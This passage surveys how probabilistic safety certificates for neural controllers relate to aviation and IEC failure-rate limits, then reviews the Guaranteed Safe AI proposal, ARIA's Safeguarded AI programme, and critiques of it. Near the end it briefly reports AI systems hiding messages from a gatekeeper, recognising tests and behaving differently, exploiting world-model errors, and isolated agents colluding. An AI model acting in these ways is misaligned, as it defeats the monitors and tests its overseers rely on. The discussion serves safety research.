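| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same limits, and its guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains where 10⁻⁹ comes from. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed a serious accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft at once, so they assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. EASA calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary.

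The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, and the combined probability of everything that can cause that condition has to stay within it. The certificates in this field assume that the sensors, processor and motors work. A controller certified at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would use up the whole limit, leaving none of it for failures of those parts.

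Regulators do not normally assign probabilities to design errors. For complex systems, they instead accept development assurance, which means planned checks on requirements, design and implementation that become stricter as the possible consequences get worse. A trained network that gives a bad command in some state has a design error rather than a broken part. A certified bound therefore covers failures caused by design errors, which the usual 10⁻⁹ calculation leaves out.

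An engineer also cannot always use the rarity of a disturbance to lower the calculated failure probability. The FAA usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions for which the aircraft is designed, such as flight in cloud. It accepts lower probabilities for some environmental conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have valid statistics. A bound that averages over gusts would need such statistics.

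Outside aviation, the general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). An emergency brake that acts less than once a year falls under the first scale in the table, and a controller that steers continuously falls under the second.

| Level | Rare demands: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
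|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The 2010 edition is still the published one, although voting on its replacement, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC's 2025 draft of the new edition, the lowest values in the table are what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. IEC also accepts in the draft that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, those built into a design. A manufacturer may still claim the target for a safety function by meeting all the standard's requirements, so a SIL rests partly on evidence of how carefully the manufacturer worked.

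The draft also divides artificial intelligence software into three classes. The standard covers class I, but covers class II only with extra requirements from a separate specification. For class III, the draft applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software.

### From episodes to hours

A certificate bounds the failure probability of one episode, meaning a run from the initial set to the horizon or the target. If each episode lasts ten seconds and the machine runs them back to back, it completes 360 per hour. A bound of 10⁻⁶ per episode then allows up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, or one in about 2,800 hours. Meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require a bound of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per episode.

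The requirement is looser for a task that happens once per flight. If a failure condition can arise only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA requires the applicant to divide the probability per flight by one hour rather than by the flight's length. A ten-second landing manoeuvre therefore needs a bound of 10⁻⁹, however long the flight.

Multiplying by 360 is valid only if every episode starts in the initial set. In the running example with the controller on, the state is outside the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 about 3% of the time, so the next episode may start from a state that the certificate does not cover. Two possible remedies are to place each episode's target inside the initial set of the next or to certify the whole hour as a single run.

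At 100 steps a second, an hour has 360,000 steps. Over that horizon, the barrier exp(30(x² − 1)) gives a failure bound of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The slightly steeper exp(35(x² − 1)), with η ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ and β ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, gives a bound of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this toy system meets the aviation limit on paper.

Reach-avoid certificates without a deadline are harder to convert to an hourly failure rate, because the rate depends on how long an episode lasts. The proof gives only an upper limit of 1/ε steps on the average length. Shorter episodes mean more of them per hour, so a safe conversion needs a lower limit on the average length.

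### The worst start and average use

A certified bound holds for the worst state in the initial set, whereas regulators use an average. EASA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times the failure condition is expected to occur over the lives of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they fly.

The worst-case bound is always safe to use here, because no average over starting states can exceed it. In the running example with the controller off, the failure probability is 0.0116 from the worst start and about 0.005 if starts are spread evenly over the initial set. Using the average would lower the figure by a factor of just over two, but the engineer would then have to show where runs begin in practice. An average can also hide a group of flights with a much higher risk, as it did for the windy days.

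For controllers that act only in rare situations, the frequency of those situations matters far more than the choice of starting state. Katz and colleagues' bound of 0.0605 on the probability of a near mid-air collision applies to each encounter, and most flight hours contain no encounter. Multiplying the bound by the number of encounters per flight hour gives a bound on the hourly rate. If every near mid-air collision counted as catastrophic, the hourly bound would meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ only with at most one encounter in about 60 million flight hours.

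### When the model may be wrong

These conversions all assume that the proof's model is right. An assessor who doubts it can write

P(failure) ≤ p + P(the model or one of its assumptions is wrong),

where p is the certified bound. This holds because the failure probability is at most p if the model is right and at most 1 if it is wrong. The probability of a wrong model is a degree of belief, since any particular model is either adequate or not. With 1% doubt, the total is about 0.01 whether p is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹², so further work on the certificate gains almost nothing.

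This inequality is conservative, because a machine with a slightly wrong model may still be quite safe. If the failure probability when the model is wrong is at most q, then a probability d that the model is wrong adds at most d × q to the overall failure probability. The running example shows how large q can be when the noise is Gaussian but stronger than assumed. The table covers one hour with the controller on and uses a barrier whose exponent is adjusted to each noise level.

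| Standard deviation of the noise | Certified bound on failure in one hour | True failure probability in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.11 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.13 | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A 10% error in the standard deviation can push the true failure probability above 10⁻⁹. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 0.13 has to add 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability for that possibility alone, which is a hundred times the aviation limit.

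If the noise is Gaussian, a thousand samples are usually enough to estimate its standard deviation to within 5%. The tails are much harder to measure. With the controller on, the edge of the safe set is more than eight standard deviations of the state from the centre. The state is most likely to get there through a single noise draw of about 7.5 standard deviations, just after one of about half that size. At 100 draws a second, Gaussian noise produces a draw of 7.5 standard deviations or more about once in 5,000 years. No recording can confirm that such draws are as rare in real noise, and measured wind has much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

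### How much testing can show

Testing the complete machine avoids the need for a noise model, but takes far too long. If failures occur at a constant rate r, the machine runs for T hours without failure with probability exp(−rT), so ruling out rates above r with 95% confidence takes about 3/r hours without failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine and 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night.

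Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and showed that models of how reliability grows as programmers fix faults do not remove the need for such long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with almost no information about the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure should give only about even odds to another T hours without one.

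Regulators accept this limit. The US rule for aircraft propellers, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets a figure of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for individual failures. It also states that at such low probabilities "absolute proof is not possible" and that applicants must rely on engineering judgment and experience.

Prior knowledge reduces the amount of testing, and a certificate can supply some. In conservative Bayesian reasoning, the assessor commits to one belief and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the model is right, in which case the certified failure rate is negligible. The remaining 10% could belong to any failure rate. After T hours without a failure, high rates are implausible because the machine would probably have failed already, and low rates do little harm. The most damaging possibility is a rate of 1/T, and the expected failure rate is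 then at most

(0.1/0.9) × 1/(eT) ≈ 0.041/T, where e ≈ 2.718.

Reaching an expected failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 4.1 × 10⁷ hours of operation. This is about one-seventieth of the hours required by the test above, but an expected rate is a weaker claim than a 95% confidence limit. A thousand machines would have to run continuously for nearly five years to accumulate those hours, which is feasible for a fleet in service but not for a trial before release.

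### Independent layers and safety cases

Engineers usually reach 10⁻⁹ by combining several layers of protection, none of which is that reliable alone. The FAA gives the example of a catastrophe that requires two failures. If one is present but undetected with probability 1/1,000, the other is allowed to occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. By the same arithmetic, a neural controller certified at 10⁻⁶ per hour could meet the limit with a backup that fails at most once in 1,000 demands. For ten-second episodes, the controller would need a bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per episode, which is a thousand times looser than without the backup but still 360 times stricter than 10⁻⁶ per episode. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes in its scope the use of conventional safety functions to guard equipment that an AI system controls.

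The two probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If 1% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a frozen sensor, the combined rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the limit. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli doubted independence even for programs written by separate teams, because experiments cannot confirm it at such low failure rates.

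A second controller certified under the same noise model adds little protection if that model is wrong. A backup with a worst-case proof helps more, because the proof doesn't assume a noise distribution.

A certificate can also serve as one line of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This fits existing practice, since the FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ target does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Applicants must justify their assumptions, and if they cannot validate a critical one, they must add margin or show that the conclusion is insensitive to it.

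An engineer can easily examine that sensitivity by recomputing the certified bound for stronger or differently shaped noise. In the running example, noise only 10% stronger raises the bound well above the limit.

### Errors in the verification software

Even if the theorem is correct, the assessor has to allow for mistakes in the program that checks its conditions, whether from ordinary bugs or from rounding. Graphics processors often work with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. In this format, 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1, so if a program stores the safety probability instead of the failure probability, the 10⁻⁹ is lost.

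Rounding also affects the certificate's conditions. An ordinary RASM needs to reach values near a million for a probability of 0.999999. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart there, so an expected decrease of 0.01 would be lost in rounding. Badings and colleagues' logarithmic certificates take much lower values, where the spacing is at most about a millionth.

Numerical optimisation can introduce larger errors. Solvers usually stop when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often about 10⁻⁸, but the one-hour barrier has β ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the growth condition is violated by 10⁻⁸ at each of 360,000 steps, the failure bound rises by 0.0036, which is millions of times the aviation limit.

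One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the result valid but makes the computation slower and the bounds somewhat less precise. Another is to recheck the conditions on the solver's function in exact arithmetic. A proof checker such as Lean, as used in *TorchLean*, reduces the amount of software the assessor has to trust. Aviation software standards also provide for tool qualification, which is evidence that a tool is reliable enough to replace a manual check.

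The verifier must check the same network that runs on the machine. Engineers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit numbers to fit a small processor, which slightly changes its commands. The certificate then has to cover this change as an additional bounded disturbance. In the running example, a constant error of 0.01 in the action would more than double the true probability of failure over an hour.

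## Quantified safety claims about general AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making the same kind of claim about AI systems in general, including household robots and medical diagnosis systems. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Alessandro Abate, who helped formulate the backward recursion for safety probabilities. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out, and that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee.

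The guarantee has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy π and world model m. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range, such as 0.999 to 1. The world model, specification, and verifier each have a counterpart in a controller proof.

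| Part of the proposal | Controller proof | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | neural network policy | u = −0.5x |
| World model | dynamics, with a noise distribution or ambiguity set | x' = x + u + v, with Gaussian v |
| Safety specification | unsafe set, horizon and required probability | stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps with probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹¹ |
| Verifier | a certificate and the program that checks it, or an interval model | exponential barrier, which bounds the failure probability by 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |

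The general definition lets the policy use its whole history of observations, because an AI system rarely observes the full state of the world, whereas the controller proofs assume that the policy observes the true state.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Their verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A barrier certificate reaches level 9, which requires a sound bound on the failure probability, while random test runs reach level 3 at most. On the scale for world models, level 3 is a probabilistic model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model soundly simplifies the laws of physics. The models used in the controller proofs reach level 3 at best, since nobody has proved that real wind follows them.

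### The research programme in 2026

*Safeguarded AI* is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. The original plan was to run AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a program that checks each output before it takes effect.

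ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million. Ammann, the programme's new director, adds in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

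The new focus on software suits the method because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its language, so a world model of it can be nearly exact. There is also a precedent in a US defence programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Physical systems remain a longer-term aim, and Ammann's plan lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the certificates the tools should support.

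Formal verification is also one of many topics in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025), a research agenda from an international conference.

### From a proof to a claim about the world

A certified number bounds the real probability of harm if five premises hold:

1. People can write harm down as a set of states to avoid.
2. Someone can build a world model whose errors have a known bound.
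3. Chance events in the model follow a known distribution, or one from a bounded ambiguity set.
4. A verifier can cope with the size of the problem.
5. The system operates only where the model holds.

### Harm as a set of states

An unsafe set is easy to write down for two aircraft that must not come within 100 feet of each other. Harm in general is harder to define because it depends on what would otherwise have happened. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Amputating a leg is harm if the leg was healthy, but not if the only alternative was death, even though the patient may end up in the same physical state either way. A proof about sets of states can capture this difference only if the state also records what the alternatives would have led to.

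Ammann's plan mentions a related kind of specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Proving that an action is safer than inaction requires an upper bound on the failure probability with the action and a lower bound without it. In the running example, starting from 0.25, the probability of failure within ten steps is at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹² with the controller on and at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with it off, so the controller provably reduces the risk. The standard barrier conditions give only the upper bound.

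Some harms may be impossible to define. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives misinformation as an example, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or what they will do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a further problem, Goodhart's law: a measurable proxy for harm may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

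Ammann replies to such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a specification does not have to capture everything people want. It can list the conditions that a particular system must avoid and treat the system's task as a separate goal, which gives a reach-avoid problem. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open for this and does not recommend the approach for chatbots.

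This reply preserves the premise for power grids and supply chains but abandons it for general-purpose assistants. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing library, complains in a comment on Ammann's reply that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of current and near-future AI when arguing that it is important.

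### A world model with bounded errors

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The controller proofs support this concern. In the running example, a 10% error in the noise level raised the true failure probability above 10⁻⁹ per hour, even though the rest of the model was exactly right.

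Dickson makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out faults in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

The gap is wider in biology. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

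Ammann answers that the model has to be sound rather than precise, meaning that every statement derived from it must be true. A model that only gives 50 degrees as an upper limit on a temperature can be sound without predicting the temperature. To screen viruses, Ammann would reject any virus with a protein that could help it enter a human cell. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

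Interval models rely on the same idea, since they include everything the real system can do and more. The extra behaviors can make the resulting bounds much less precise. With coarse cells, Katz and colleagues' upper bound on the collision probability was 1.0. For a sound model of an economy, the bound might never fall below 1.0, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful models of this kind are feasible.

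Soundness is also harder to establish in biology. An interval model's soundness follows from the equations of motion, but no equations show that a sequence is harmless if it cannot help a virus enter a cell. Dickson notes that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA, which a test for viral entry would miss. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal with Ammann, suggests a simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's reply: a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof would then only have to cover the machine, because the board would remain responsible for the biology.

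Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a successful plan needs accurate predictions only along the path it takes, while a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This argument is stronger, but it supports writing world models down more than trusting the safety probability computed from them.

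They account for the remaining errors with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 100 steps a second, the bound for one hour (360,000 steps) is about 0.70. Strictly, ε has to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If it bounds only the overall chance at each step, the guarantee is 1 − nε, or 0.64.

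A capable AI system makes ε hard to estimate, because its choice of actions affects how often the model is wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose that one plan in a million is dangerous but looks safe in the model. A system that searches through a million independent plans has a 63% chance of meeting at least one such plan, and it may well choose that plan if the same error makes it look unusually good. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on the plans such a search selects.

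### Chance and ambiguity

Dickson also criticises the proposal for promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, now at ARIA, replies that the proposal does not depend on zero failure rates, since the specification can itself state a probability of harm. The formal definition also allows the world model to return a set of distributions, which covers the ambiguity sets described earlier. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and verifying the specification against each one. The set-erosion papers take the same approach to a drone in wind that is bounded but otherwise unknown.

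Choosing the set is the hard part. If it contains every possible human reaction to a message, it includes the most harmful one, so the certified probability of harm may be 1. A smaller set gives a better bound, but the bound holds only if people's actual reactions fall within the set.

Data can help where events are frequent. But certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per step without assumptions about rare jumps takes about three million independent samples, which nobody can collect for events such as financial crises. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would require modellers to measure their own ignorance perfectly. Ammann again responds by limiting the approach to domains with solid science and little chaotic behaviour. These can include domains involving people, where the actions of many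 individuals average out.

Bengio has proposed a Bayesian alternative, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. A neural network learns to sample theories of the world in proportion to their posterior probability given the data. More training should bring the samples closer to the exact posterior, but it does not improve the prior. In the earlier example of a machine with an unknown gain, the same data gave failure probabilities from 0.1% to 8%, depending on the prior. A theory with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data.

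### Whether a verifier can cope

Neural certificates have covered every state only for systems with up to five variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro does not expect current methods for bounding a network's outputs to work on such models either.

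One approach is to check what the AI system proposes without verifying the network itself. In Omohundro's version, the system must supply a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it, and blocks the solution if the check fails.

A barrier certificate can serve as a gatekeeper too. Suppose an unverified AI system chooses the action u in the running example. The gatekeeper accepts an action only if

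E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β

at the current state, with B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)) and β = 10⁻¹⁰. Otherwise it substitutes the backup action u = −0.5x, which always passes. At x = 0.5, it accepts any action that would bring the state to within about 0.32 of the centre before the noise arrives. By the usual barrier proof, the failure probability over ten steps is at most η + 10β ≈ 10⁻⁹, whichever network proposed the actions. The network can be of any size, but the gatekeeper has to know the physics, the noise distribution and the current state.

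For harder problems, someone has to find the proofs, and the evidence that this can be done has moved strongly in the proponents' favour. Ammann's reply cited a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on a benchmark of formal mathematics. In November 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a proof of the hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, so a computer has checked every step. The length and difficulty of a proof are now much smaller obstacles than when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper.

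A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from given axioms and definitions, but not that a world model is true. That is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about mathematical objects. A proof about a power grid, however, would apply to the real grid only if its equations describe that grid.

Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but that modelling and specification were harder, and major help with those might come only from superintelligent AI, when it would be too late. Ammann expects AI to help with modelling sooner, by drafting parts of a model and looking for counterexamples while people audit the result. The programme accepts in its 2026 plan that, as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and assumptions.

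Some of the guarantees the proposal allows are also weaker than a barrier's. At levels 6 and 7 of the verifier scale, an estimate would converge to the right answer if the computation ran forever, but a computation that stops may have missed a rare kind of failure. A barrier gives a valid bound once its conditions pass the check.

A gatekeeper also controls only the effects that its specification covers. For example, an AI system could hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the system can convey only one bit of information, by answering or declining to answer. One commenter points out that the time or energy the system uses to answer could convey more information.

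### Staying where the model holds

A certificate for a controller applies only within the modelled region and under the modelled noise. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches control to a trustworthy backup when the two differ. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it would have to pass verification again or shut down safely.

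Ammann describes an arrangement in which an unverified controller may act as long as a backup could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead. If a safe backup exists, this partly answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only for short periods.

A guarantee holds only if its model is accurate, and a monitor tests whether it is. This answers an objection from Hatfield-Dodds, who supports monitoring but calls it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. A more serious problem is that monitors can miss errors. In Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, each monitor missed a 5% loss of control strength in more than half of the runs. An alarm may also come too late. A backup controller can brake a car after an alarm, but nobody can recall a dangerous recipe once an AI system has published it.

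The deployed machine must also match the one in the proof. Dickson argues that confirming this would take continuous physical inspection, and that a user who reaches a chatbot over the internet has no way to check. Ammann proposes combining cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system with tamper-resistant hardware.

The failure probabilities of safeguards, such as a controller and its backup, can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could apply to several AI models that screen the same inputs for malicious content. But the evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had acted together, so the failure rates of copies of a model cannot simply be multiplied.

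### Probabilities in AI safety cases

AI developers have begun to write safety cases that do not depend on a formal world model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces them as evidence-based safety arguments and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. These arguments do not provide certified bounds on the probability of harm. OpenAI gives figures for some safeguards, such as a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that figure measures response time rather than the probability of harm.

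Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to go further, so that society can set a limit on the annual rate of harmful events of a given size. They accept that testing alone can support a failure-rate estimate in simple cases. In their example, an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. But establishing that with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, by the same calculation as for flight hours.

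It also requires the test to resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to autonomous cars, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently.

Max Tegmark argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as drugs without such bounds are. The bounds for a drug come from clinical trials, and its effects do not change because it is in a trial. An AI system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so a comparable bound would need either a sound world model or tests that the system cannot tell apart from real use.
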